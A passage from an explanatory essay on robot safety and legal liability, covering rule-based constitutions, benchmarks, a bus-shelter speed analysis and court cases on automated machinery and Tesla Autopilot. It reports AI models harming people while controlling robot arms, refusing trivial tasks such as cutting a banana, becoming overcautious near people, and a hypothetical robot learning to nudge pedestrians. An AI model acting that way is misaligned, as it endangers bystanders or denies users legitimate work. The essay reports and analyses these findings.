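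| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal score | Score with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would think, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The constitution with 128 generated rules had the best average of any tested, 84.3%, but most of its advantage came from the reversed test. In normal use it scored only about four points higher than having no rules, and even that gain is uncertain because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. It also did slightly worse in normal use than two lines that resemble the law's reasonable person standard. It was almost 300,000 characters long, which few people would read and which would slow a robot down.

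To amend a rule, a language model generates a case where the rule gives a bad result and then adds an exception. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because it would have to cut the patient. The suggested amendment lets the robot minimise harm instead. This is sensible, but it requires the robot to weigh harms, which a fixed rule was supposed to avoid. Amendments also don't always help. After ten rounds of amendment, the score for Asimov's laws had fallen to 81.5% in normal use. In live trials with a different constitution, a model refused to approve cutting a banana because the banana was fragile.

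A robot can also know a rule and fail to apply it to what it sees. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), using a second version of the benchmark. Three leading models of the time identified the likely injury in about 92% of written scenarios. On videos, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. The researchers also gave models a robot's physical limits, such as the weight each arm could carry, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke these limits in 39% to 75% of cases. Extra training on 200 examples produced a model with fewer violations than any of the others.

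Newer models still make dangerous mistakes when they control a robot. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) gave six current models control of robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. One task asked the robot to put a hot pan into someone's hands. Harm rates ranged from about 9% to 77%, counting near misses and property damage as well as injuries. Giving the robot a written safety policy and adding separate checks based on it before each task, action and irreversible step reduced these rates. On the physical robot, some models instead became too cautious when people were nearby.

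Google DeepMind has also moved from questions about safety to tests of what a model does. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's latest model stopped a humanoid when someone was near and restarted it only once the area was clear. This is encouraging for bystanders, but *ARC* (2026) notes that passing the benchmark does not certify a complete robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

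### When breaking a rule is safer

The main advantage of fixed rules is that people can check them. An engineer can prove that a planner keeps the robot a safe distance from bystanders, a regulator can read how the rules are ranked, and an injured person's lawyer can ask which rule the robot broke. A decision based on a sum of weighted probabilities is much harder to challenge. But following a good rule is sometimes dangerous.

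New York's highest court dealt with this in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939). Anna Tedla and her brother were walking along a highway, where a statute required pedestrians to keep to the left, facing traffic. They walked on the right because traffic on the other side was very heavy, while few cars were coming up behind them. Ellman's car hit them, injuring Tedla and killing her brother. Ellman argued that they were negligent simply because they broke the statute. At that time, a finding of negligence would have defeated the claims entirely.

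The court disagreed. The rule about facing traffic was meant to keep pedestrians safe, and the custom behind it had always had exceptions. The judges would not assume that the legislature wanted people to obey the rule when doing so put them in greater danger. They distinguished the rule from a statute that requires a definite safeguard, such as lights on a vehicle at night.

A robot programmed with the statute alone would have walked into the heavier traffic. Rule designers can reply that the fault is in the list of rules, not the method. A rulebook could rank avoiding collisions above walking on the left, and an amended constitution could include the exception. But someone must either foresee the problem or let the robot judge when a rule no longer serves its purpose. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can cover everything and that a model needs common sense to interpret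 one, but relying more on common sense makes a robot's behavior harder to predict from its rules.

Developers also respond that rules can be combined with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that reasons about whether an action is safe and can also trigger lower-level protection against collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Layering works best if the layers fail for different reasons, since two layers that depend on the same camera may both miss the same child.

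The distinction in *Tedla* suggests a way to divide a robot's rules. A limit on how hard the robot may press against a person is a definite safeguard, and the software should not be able to override it. Rules about which side to use, when to cross a line or where to wait exist to keep traffic orderly and safe, so they need exceptions for cases where obeying them would endanger someone. The robot should record its reason each time it uses an exception, because a court will want to know whether the danger was real.

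## One hazard judged by negligence, expected harm and fixed rules

Negligence, expected-harm planning and fixed rules often lead a robot to move the same way. Their differences are easiest to see in a small, ordinary hazard. Suppose a delivery robot drives along a sidewalk at 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, and passes close to a bus shelter. An advertising panel hides anyone stepping out until they are 0.8 metres in front of the robot. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². All figures for this robot are invented.

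Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before it responds plus the distance it needs for braking:

- **From 1.5 m/s:** 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 1.2 m
- **From 0.8 m/s:** 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = about 0.45 m

At full speed the robot would still be moving at about 1.1 m/s when it reached her. Slowing to 0.8 m/s for the 10 metres around the shelter adds about 6 seconds to the trip, which costs about 3 cents if the company values time at $20 an hour.

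Companies have already adopted something close to a fixed rule for bus shelters. Serve decided to slow its robots near them. GRASP Lab reports that Coco told its remote operators never to steer through one, however clear the way looks. One operator had done so in Chicago in March 2026 to get around a post. The danger in the shelter crashes was glass that the sensors could hardly detect, not a hidden person.

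### A busy shelter

If many people use the shelter, each pass at full speed might carry a 1 in a million chance of seriously injuring someone. At $1 million per injury, the expected harm is $1 per pass. If slowing to 0.8 m/s prevents nearly all of that harm at a cost of 3 cents, the planner slows down.

A rule that the robot must be able to stop within the distance it can see gives the same answer without any probability, because 1.2 metres is more than 0.8. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, worked out a rule of this kind for cars passing parked vehicles. The speed must stay below

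*v* = √(*t*² × *a*² + 2 × *a* × *s*) − *t* × *a*

where *t* is the response time, *a* is the braking and *s* is the distance to the possible collision. For the robot this comes to about 1.16 m/s. It could therefore pass at 1.1 m/s and stop with about 7 centimetres to spare, losing only 2.4 seconds.

Cars lose far more time under the rule. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three large recreational vehicles in a narrow street. With moderate assumptions about braking and walking speed, the rule lengthened the trip from 16.8 to 29.1 seconds, and the car passed each vehicle at less than walking pace. With extreme assumptions, the trip took 76 seconds. A sidewalk robot already moves at walking pace, so the rule is much easier to defend for robots than for cars.

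Even this simple rule works only if she steps across the robot's path rather than toward the robot. If she walks toward it at 1.6 m/s while it travels at 0.8 m/s, they meet in a third of a second, when the robot has barely begun to brake.

Other fixed rules lead to a different result. Graubohm and colleagues point out that Mobileye's formal driving rules free a car from responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area if the car stops accelerating once she is visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than hers. The delivery robot would average about 1.4 m/s at full speed, so it would meet both conditions if it knocked down a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, but fail the second if she were frail and walked at 0.8 m/s. Mobileye wrote the conditions for cars, which are much faster than pedestrians, so they may be the wrong ones for a sidewalk.

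A court would probably expect the robot to slow down too. The Hand formula favours slowing down by about 30 to 1, and people come out of bus shelters all day. The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) concerned a driver who had seen a school minibus stop on a country road but made no allowance for a child crossing, and was going too fast when she stepped out from behind it. A company that knows where the shelters are has even more warning than he had.

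### A quiet shelter

At a shelter that hardly anyone uses, the chance of a serious injury might be 1 in 100 million per pass. The expected harm is now 1 cent, so the planner doesn't slow the robot. The stopping rule still slows it because the distances haven't changed.

The company can reasonably defend the planner's choice not to slow down. Slowing to 0.8 m/s at shelters like this costs about $3 million for each serious injury it prevents, and the same money might prevent several injuries at busier places. But the company also has to know that the shelter is quiet. The planner would slow down if the chance of a serious injury were above roughly 1 in 30 million per pass. To show with 95% confidence that the real chance is below that, the company would need about 90 million passes without a serious injury. Hardly any operator could record that many passes at one kind of shelter, so the company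 would have to estimate the chance with a model.

Negligence is harder to predict here. The High Court's *Jessica Rose Gadsby v Julie Hayes (formerly Emms)* (2024), a case about a 12-year-old girl hit on a pedestrian crossing, sets out the usual English test. A driver must take reasonable precautions if a reasonably careful driver would have seen a real risk of danger emerging, but need not take extraordinary precautions against a mere possibility that would not have occurred to a reasonably careful driver. The judgment also repeats an earlier warning against turning stopping distances into a "fixed framework or formula" for judging a driver. So an injured pedestrian would not win just by showing that 1.2 metres is more than 0.8.

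The company could cite *Bolton v Stone*, in which the risk was small enough to ignore. The pedestrian could answer with *Wagon Mound No. 2*, in which ignoring even a small risk required a good reason, and argue that saving 3 cents is not a good reason. She could also propose a cheaper precaution, such as passing at 1.1 m/s, which costs about 1.3 cents. The plain Hand formula still wouldn't require it, but it would be required if the company had to spend up to twice the value of the expected harm it prevents, which is the starting point Britain's safety regulator uses for low risks to the public.

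Moving away from the shelter may have almost no downside. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier research showing that sideways distance is the most important protection against hidden hazards. On a wide sidewalk, the robot could pass a metre further out and see around the panel sooner. If the company had considered only full speed and 0.8 m/s, the pedestrian's best argument would probably be that the company's calculation was correct but left out the best option.

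### A defibrillator delivery

If the robot is instead carrying a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest and has to pass the busy shelter, its planner has to weigh a stranger's safety against the patient's life rather than against a late dinner.

Some evidence on how much six seconds affect survival comes from research on drones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*, say that the chance of survival falls by about 7% to 10% for every minute that resuscitation and defibrillation are delayed. About 8% to 10% of patients survive to leave hospital. Delivering a defibrillator quickly also doesn't ensure that it is used. In a Swedish study, drones arrived before the ambulance in 37 cases, of which 18 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Bystanders attached the pads in six, and two of those patients needed and received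 a shock.

These figures allow a rough estimate. If six seconds reduce an 8% chance of survival by 0.7% of its value, and only 2 deliveries in 37 lead to a shock, then

0.08 × 0.007 × 2 ÷ 37 = about 1 in 33,000.

That is the chance that saving six seconds saves a life. At the federal value of $9.4 million per death prevented, that chance is worth about $285, compared with $1 of expected harm at the shelter. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the planner would still make the robot hurry. A stopping rule without exceptions would make it slow down as usual.

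The English Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954). Firemen were called to a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle a few hundred yards away, and the only lorry available had no way of securing the heavy jack they needed. When the driver braked, the jack moved and badly injured a fireman, who lost his claim. Lord Justice Denning said that a court must balance the risk against the end to be achieved, and that saving life justifies considerable risk but making a profit is very different. He still thought that fire engines and ambulances shouldn't run red lights, because that risk was too great.

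*Watt* gives the robot's operator only limited help. The injured man was a fireman, and Lord Justice Singleton emphasised that the crew were prepared to take the risk, whereas nobody asked the person behind the advertising panel to accept one.

The principles that D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) propose in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* would rule out hurrying. Their basic principle forbids an automated vehicle to breach its duty of care to one road user in order to help another. They would let it break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision, but only if obeying the rule would do more harm and nobody else is put at unreasonable risk. The defence of necessity can excuse a driver who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, but they warn that moving into an area the vehicle can't see may count as negligence instead, because nobody can reasonably determine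 what harm the move will do. The robot at the shelter is in a similar position.

This seems too strict if it rules out any extra risk to a bystander, since nobody could then drive an ambulance quickly. California's approach is more flexible. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 730. Emergency Vehicle Exemption (Veh. Code, § 21055)* (2024), the driver of an authorised emergency vehicle may break certain traffic rules when responding to an emergency. He must show red warning lights and sound a siren when reasonably necessary. A jury can still find him negligent if he did not take reasonable care in the circumstances. Without the warnings he loses the exemption, and one California court held that the emergency then doesn't lower the standard of care either.

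A delivery robot isn't an authorised emergency vehicle, so it could not use this exemption. A court could still ask similar questions about it, such as whether it sounded a warning before it reached the panel and whether it could have moved further out or taken another street. English courts also ask about warnings in ordinary driving. Road Traffic Accident Law describes a case in which the trial judge said that a driver who should realise that danger may emerge ought to slow down, sound his horn or do both. Sounding a warning is a weak substitute for slowing down, because it will not help a deaf pedestrian and might startle someone into the robot's path.

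Hurrying also gains less than the comparison with 0.8 m/s suggests, because at 1.1 m/s the robot can stop in time and loses only 2.4 seconds instead of six. On the same rough figures, avoiding that 2.4-second delay has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of saving a life, which is still higher than the chance of injuring someone. But the operator could probably save more time by sending the robot out sooner or choosing a clearer route.

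### Where the methods differ

| | Expected harm | Fixed rule | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information required | The chance and severity of each injury, and the cost of delay | What the robot can see, how fast it stops, and how people may move | What the company knew or should have known, the precautions available and the circumstances |
| Time of the decision | Designers set the values in advance, and the planner applies them moments before each movement | When somebody writes the rule | After an injury, although the company has to anticipate the result |
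| Who can contest it | Mostly the maker's own staff, until a regulator or court obtains the figures | Anyone who can read the rule, if its authors publish it | The injured person and the company |
| Typical failure | A wrong probability or price hides a rare disaster | An assumption is false, or nobody foresaw the case | It comes too late for the first victim and gives engineers little guidance |

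Expected-harm planning and fixed rules fail in partly opposite ways. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the results of their actions, notes that a system can stay within a limit on expected harm and still cause a rare catastrophe. Methods that guard against the worst case avoid this only if somebody has chosen the right range of cases to guard against.

### Combining them

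One answer is to use each method for what it does best. Fixed rules would set outer limits on what the robot may do, the planner would minimise expected harm within those limits, and after an injury courts would judge both the rules and the planner by the negligence standard.

Engineers already build the first two layers. In *Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026), a car must keep a minimum distance from every position that its software predicts for other road users. It then picks the most comfortable movement that satisfies this rule. The rule protects people only if the software has predicted their movements, so in the bus shelter case, someone would have to add an imaginary pedestrian behind the panel.

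D'Amato and colleagues propose three zones around a vehicle. The outer one concerns comfort, the middle one marks the distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks a collision. They would not use Mobileye's following distance for the middle zone, because it is considerably longer than the law requires and could prevent a car from swerving to avoid danger.

A combined design could limit the robot to 1.1 m/s at both shelters and let the planner go slower at the busy one when people are waiting. The robot would then pass the quiet shelter at 1.1 m/s, even though the planner alone would have kept it at 1.5 m/s. For the defibrillator, a written exception to the rule could allow a higher speed only if a dispatcher has confirmed the emergency, the robot is sounding a warning and it has moved as far from the panel as it can. If the robot hit someone anyway, a jury could ask whether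 the exception was reasonable and whether the robot should have used it there.

But whoever sets the outer limits may have made nearly all the moral decisions already. If the limits are tight, the planner has little left to choose, and if they are loose, the robot again trades a stranger's safety against delay. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with an invented example in which a car approaches pedestrians on a sidewalk at 15 m/s. Whatever the car does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them will step into the road. If the designers accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car continues at full speed. If they accept only a lower chance, it stops or moves over. Under some other ways of measuring risk, it slows gently, although this makes a collision more likely because some pedestrians take the slowing as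 an invitation to cross.

Courts can't fully correct a badly chosen limit because they see only the cases in which someone was hurt and sued. Graubohm and colleagues think that developers should not decide alone which collisions a vehicle doesn't have to avoid, and they call for a public debate. Few cities are likely to hold such a debate about bus shelters, but a city could require operators to publish their robots' stopping distance and the walking speed they assume for a person the robot can't see. It could then refuse a permit if it found either figure unacceptable.

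## How courts have judged automated machinery

Judges were deciding who pays for injuries caused by unattended machines long before delivery robots existed. The early machines were simple, and one could only fire a gun when somebody touched a wire.

### Spring guns

In 1825 a man named Holbrook set a spring gun in his walled garden after thieves took flowers and roots worth at least £20. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a case summary for law students, the garden was a mile from his home and he put up no notice. A nineteen-year-old named Bird went in after an escaped peafowl, set off the gun and was badly wounded above the knee.

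Bird won his claim in *Bird v Holbrook* (Burrough and Best, 1828). Burrough reasoned that Holbrook, if he had been there, could not even have taken Bird into custody, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

The best-known American case is the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Intruders had been breaking into the Brineys' empty farmhouse for ten years. Edward Briney fixed a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. He first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

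The court relied on the rule that an owner has no more right to use force through a machine than he has in person. Bird's claim had depended partly on the lack of a warning, but under the American rule a warning sign would not have given Briney a right to shoot, because nobody may use deadly force merely to protect property.

Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, applied the case to security robots. Spring guns can't tell a burglar from anyone else, a problem that a robot might avoid. In one case cited in *Katko*, a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shop. But better cameras would not have spared Briney liability, because Katko really was a thief. A guard may use serious force to save his own life, but that justification doesn't cover a robot alone in an empty building, where there is no life to protect.

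These cases concern force that somebody meant to use, so they have little bearing on an accident like Perez's, but they limit what a delivery company may deliberately program its robots to do. A courier can't shove a slow pedestrian out of his way, so the company can't have its robot nudge people until they move, even if a planner that minimises expected harm would rate a gentle nudge as less harmful than waiting.

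The outcome is less certain if the robot learns to nudge people by itself. Larson, dissenting in *Katko*, thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to frighten him. If they did not intend injury, he thought they should be liable only for negligence. On his approach, a company that never wanted its robots to nudge anyone would face a negligence claim. Its position would be worse if it had seen the behaviour in its logs and let it continue because deliveries were faster.

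### The turntable

Henry Stout, aged six, was hurt while playing on a railway turntable, a platform for turning locomotives around. It stood in the open, about a quarter of a mile from the railway's depot. Employees knew children played on it, according to Quimbee's *Sioux City & Pacific Railroad Co. v. Stout*, but the railway had neither locked nor fenced it.

Henry won at trial, and the company appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Railroad Company v. Stout* (usually dated 1873, but decided in January 1874). It held that the company could be liable for negligence even though Henry was on its land without permission. It also held that a jury should decide whether there was negligence if people could honestly draw different conclusions from the facts, even if the facts are undisputed. A robot company that admits everything shown in a video of an accident therefore can't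 count on a judge to rule that it was careful.

The Court later narrowed the protection. In *United Zinc v. Britt* (1922), two boys died after swimming in a chemical company's poisoned pool, and their parents lost because nothing showed that the pool had attracted the boys onto the land. The House of Lords was more generous in 1972, when it held a British railway liable to a child who reached the line through a fence the railway knew was broken.

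A child injured by a delivery robot usually has a stronger case than Henry did, because the robot moves under its own power and goes where children are entitled to be, whereas Henry was trespassing and the turntable moved only because children pushed it. The turntable cases apply more directly to a robot depot with a gap in its fence, or to a humanoid that its owner leaves switched on in an open garage, where the precaution may cost no more than a lock.

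### The pilot on autopilot

On the morning of 18 July 1947, an American army fighter was crossing Ohio on autopilot at 220 mph when it hit a small private plane, killing its pilot, Walter Hyde, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. Their families sued the government. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals and never seen the other plane. He did not know he had hit a plane until he got back to base.

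In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found a pilot negligent because he had failed to keep a proper lookout and had broken the civil aviation rules. The judge described the duty to keep a "proper and constant lookout" as "unavoidable" for those in charge of a plane under "robot control", particularly on a recognised airway. The judge did not explain why looking every 15 seconds was inadequate, but the reason may be that a plane at 220 mph travels about 4,800 feet in that time, which is more than nine-tenths of a mile.

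The same reasoning could count against a company that asks one person to watch many robots. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remote operator has ten video feeds and spends 1.5 seconds on each, so she sees each robot once every 15 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers about 22 metres between looks, and it can reverse into someone in a small fraction of that distance.

But the army's autopilot only flew the plane. It could not see, so the pilot was the only lookout. A delivery robot has cameras and is supposed to do most of the watching itself, which gives its operator a better excuse for watching less. That excuse depends on evidence that the robot detects hazards well enough. If its rear sensors often miss people, the company still lacks a proper lookout behind the robot, however good the forward cameras are.

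*Brouse* is a short decision by a single trial judge that few later courts have cited, so it carries limited authority. It is still a clear early rejection of the idea that a person in charge of a machine may stop watching once the automation is on. Lawyers now argue about the same idea in cases over Tesla's driver assistance.

### A robot maker wins for lack of proof

Michael Payne ran a robot that handled aluminium wheels at a factory in Fayetteville, Arkansas. On 27 September 1994 he sent his co-workers on a break and stayed in the robot's cell, the enclosed area where it worked. Nobody saw the accident, but one co-worker returned to find him trapped between the gripper arm and a wheel inside a drilling machine. He died two days later.

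His estate sued the robot's maker, ABB, for negligence and strict liability. ABB admitted that the robot had no device to detect a person entering its area, that a programming error could make it move unexpectedly, and that it did not meet part of an American safety standard on slow-speed operation.

The estate still lost without a trial. In *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc* (1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that a possible cause is not proof of the actual one, and nobody had shown that a programming error occurred. The breach of the standard was irrelevant because the robot had been running at full test speed, while the employer's own rules allowed only a quarter of that with someone inside the cell. The court also said the robot was not defective merely because, in hindsight, the missing detector might have prevented the accident.

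The decision is less favourable to robot makers than the result suggests. The judges accepted that a missing safety device can help prove negligence or a defect, especially if the industry commonly uses it or an expert testifies that the machine is dangerous without it. Payne's estate had offered only ABB's admissions, with no expert, depositions or affidavits. Perez is in a better position because she has video of the robot moving, but she would still be wise to find an expert who can connect the movement to a sensor or a design choice.

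### Wanda Holbrook's death

Wanda Holbrook maintained robots at Ventra Ionia, a car parts factory in Michigan. One assembly line there made trailer hitches in six enclosed zones separated by retractable walls. A safety interlock stops a machine when someone opens its door or guard. To enter a zone on this line, a worker pressed a button outside it and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose, while the rest of the line kept running.

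On 7 July 2015, a robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 for a hitch, couldn't lift it, and got stuck. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) describes what both sides think probably happened next. To free the robot, Holbrook climbed over the wall into zone 140 instead of using the door, so the interlock never stopped that zone. After she moved the stuck robot, a sensor apparently reported that a fixture was empty when it still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error. A robot from zone 130 then brought in another hitch and crushed her head.

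Within hours, the line was reprogrammed to shut down completely whenever anyone opened a door. Her husband, William, argued that it should have worked that way from the start. He sued six companies in 2017, including the ones below.

| Company | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A robot maker | None of its machines were near the accident | The judge dismissed it in 2019 |
| FANUC's Japanese and American companies | FANUC supplied robots for the line | The parties agreed to drop them in June 2021 |
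| Flex-N-Gate | Bought the robots and ordered the line | The judge dismissed the claims in September 2021 |
| Prodomax | Designed, built and installed the line | Four product liability claims survived |

Prodomax was the integrator, the company that turns separate robots into a working system. Its place in the case makes sense because the danger came mostly from the combination. A robot that places a hitch in an apparently empty fixture is working as intended. The walls, the sensors and the program that controlled all the zones determined whether a person might be standing there. A delivery company that connects a bought robot to a lift, an automatic gate or its own dispatch software takes on a similar role.

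William Holbrook's separate negligence claim failed because the judge held that the programming was a product or part of one, and in any case a feature of the line's design. That brought the claim under Michigan's product liability statute, which caps damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent. Holbrook had argued that the programming wasn't a product, which would have avoided the cap. *Software Liability* (2022), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, calls the ruling a possible outlier, since most courts had been reluctant to treat software as a product. The ruling hurt Holbrook, although injured people often want software to count as a product because then they don't have to prove carelessness.

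Prodomax tried to defeat the remaining claims by arguing that climbing the wall was a misuse nobody could have foreseen. But its own engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people crossing between zones. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches above a platform in front of it. The judge concluded that Prodomax had in fact foreseen the misuse.

Under that reasoning, a company that takes a precaution loses only the defence that the danger was unforeseeable. The judge accepted that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, in which case Prodomax could still win. A robot maker that fits a cut-off in case children climb on its machine can't later call climbing unforeseeable, but it can argue that the cut-off was good enough.

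No court appears to have decided whether this line was defective. Law360's timeline of the litigation, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, ends with the September 2021 ruling and lists no trial or settlement.

### Why injured workers sue the suppliers

Neither family sued the employer. Under workers' compensation, an injured employee or her family receives set benefits without proving fault, but generally can't sue the employer for negligence, so anyone seeking full damages has to sue another company. According to an earlier opinion in *Holbrook* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, Holbrook's employer stopped paying benefits in 2016, saying that she had acted outside the scope of her job, and then settled for $125,000.

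The arrangement distorts the case law. Safety regulators fined Ventra $7,000 over its lockout procedures, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. They also cited Payne's employer for removing safety devices, but withdrew the citation after the employer agreed to make changes. No jury weighed either employer's conduct in a negligence claim, and the suppliers could use that conduct in their own defence.

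The suppliers could also argue that the victims were at fault. Payne's employer blamed his inattention, and Holbrook had climbed a wall. In the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, in 1984, a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience became trapped between a robot and a steel pole meant to limit its movement. A case report in the CDC's archive suggests that his own behaviour may have been the major factor, because his employer had trained him not to enter the robot's working area while it was running.

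Someone walking past a delivery robot has no such procedures to ignore, so these arguments mostly don't apply. But she has no guaranteed benefits if she can't prove her claim. She can sue the operator as well as the maker; in these factory cases, the equivalent of suing the operator would have been suing the employer. Perez was working for the university when the robot hit her, so workers' compensation may cover some of her losses without protecting Starship, which did not employ her.

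### A machine that does what it is told

Ryan Calo, a law professor, studied hundreds of American cases from about six decades to see how judges think about robots. In *Robots in American Law* (2016), he concluded that judges' views of robots were poor and increasingly out of date. He wrote in a 2016 Slate article, *What the History of Robotics Law Says About Its Future*, that the robot was often incidental to the dispute. But judges repeatedly pictured a robot as a machine that follows its program and has no discretion.

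*Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2017) found that judges picture a robot as a machine that only follows instructions, even in cases about people. In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a boy let a girl who couldn't drive take the wheel of his father's Jeep and called out directions. He changed his mind about a turn, she tried to obey, and the Jeep crashed. The father sued her and lost. The court compared her to a robot, so any negligence was the boy's. In a 1987 tax case, a Maryland court held that the mechanical singing animals at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants did not "perform", because a pre-programmed robot has no skill and leaves no room for spontaneous mistakes.

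Calo found the comparisons with people by searching case summaries for the word "robot", which he admits is an imperfect method. A judge who calls a nervous witness robotic may know well how a modern robot works. Calo also accepts that the judges' picture of robots was fairly accurate for most of the machines courts had seen.

It fits the production line that killed Wanda Holbrook. A program controlled when each robot on that line moved, but following the program did not make the robots predictable. The robot from zone 130 probably did exactly what its program required given the sensor's reading, and nobody had wanted the result.

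The picture fits learned systems less well because they can surprise their programmers. Calo calls this emergent behaviour, and he avoids the word "autonomous" because it suggests an intention that robots don't have.

A judge who mistakenly believes that machines only do what people tell them could make two opposite errors. In *Frye* the blame passed to whoever gave the instruction, but nobody instructs a trained robot to reverse into a parking attendant. If the judge looks for a faulty command and finds none, he may decide that nobody was careless and overlook the decisions people made about training, testing and how fast the robot may reverse. He may also dismiss the company's claim that the robot surprised everyone, which would help the bystander but rest on the same mistaken belief.

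*Payne* could be an obstacle even for a judge who understands the technology. The estate lost partly because it could not show that a programming error had caused the robot to move. With a neural network there may be no single error for an expert to find, so a court that required proof of one would reject almost every claim. Some courts avoid this problem by inferring negligence from the accident itself.

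## How courts have judged driver assistance

Driver assistance is automation that steers or brakes while a human driver must keep watching. After a crash, an injured bystander can blame the driver for not paying attention. But watching a machine that rarely needs help is tedious, and people do it badly. Courts therefore have to divide the blame between a driver who stopped watching and a company whose design allowed or even encouraged this. *Brouse*, the 1949 decision about an army pilot on autopilot, gives little guidance because nobody sued the autopilot's maker.

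### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He was on the phone to an airline, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. When he dropped the phone and reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

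Beth Bloom, a federal trial judge in southern Florida, set out the largely undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 150 feet away. McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph, that would have given him about 11 seconds.

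Autopilot had also locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He could end a lockout by shifting into park and back into drive, so he often pulled over, did that and carried on. On the final drive, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

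### What the judge left to the jury

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to decide the case without a trial, and in June 2025 she refused on the two main claims. A judge at that stage must read the evidence in the injured side's favour, so Bloom decided only that a jury could reasonably find Autopilot defective.

One alleged defect was that drivers could turn on Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. In the owner's manual, Tesla said that Autopilot's steering was for highways and limited-access roads, and warned against using it where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. The car still let McGee turn it on along Card Sound Road, where people often walk. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla never replied to the recommendation, though one of the plaintiffs' experts said the company had the technology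 to restrict Autopilot in this way.

The plaintiffs also challenged how Autopilot monitored drivers. The system measured attention by detecting force on the steering wheel. According to Marquette University Law School, some owners imitated that force by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

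The plaintiffs had more difficulty showing that these defects caused the crash. Their experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. But one of them, Mary Cummings, thought the remedy Tesla introduced in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. Bloom held that a crash can have several legal causes. In her view, a jury could find that the design had made McGee complacent, even though he accepted that he was responsible for driving safely.

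The plaintiffs had brought four claims and also asked for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

| Claim | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, in strict liability | An unreasonably dangerous design that was a substantial cause of the harm | Went to the jury |
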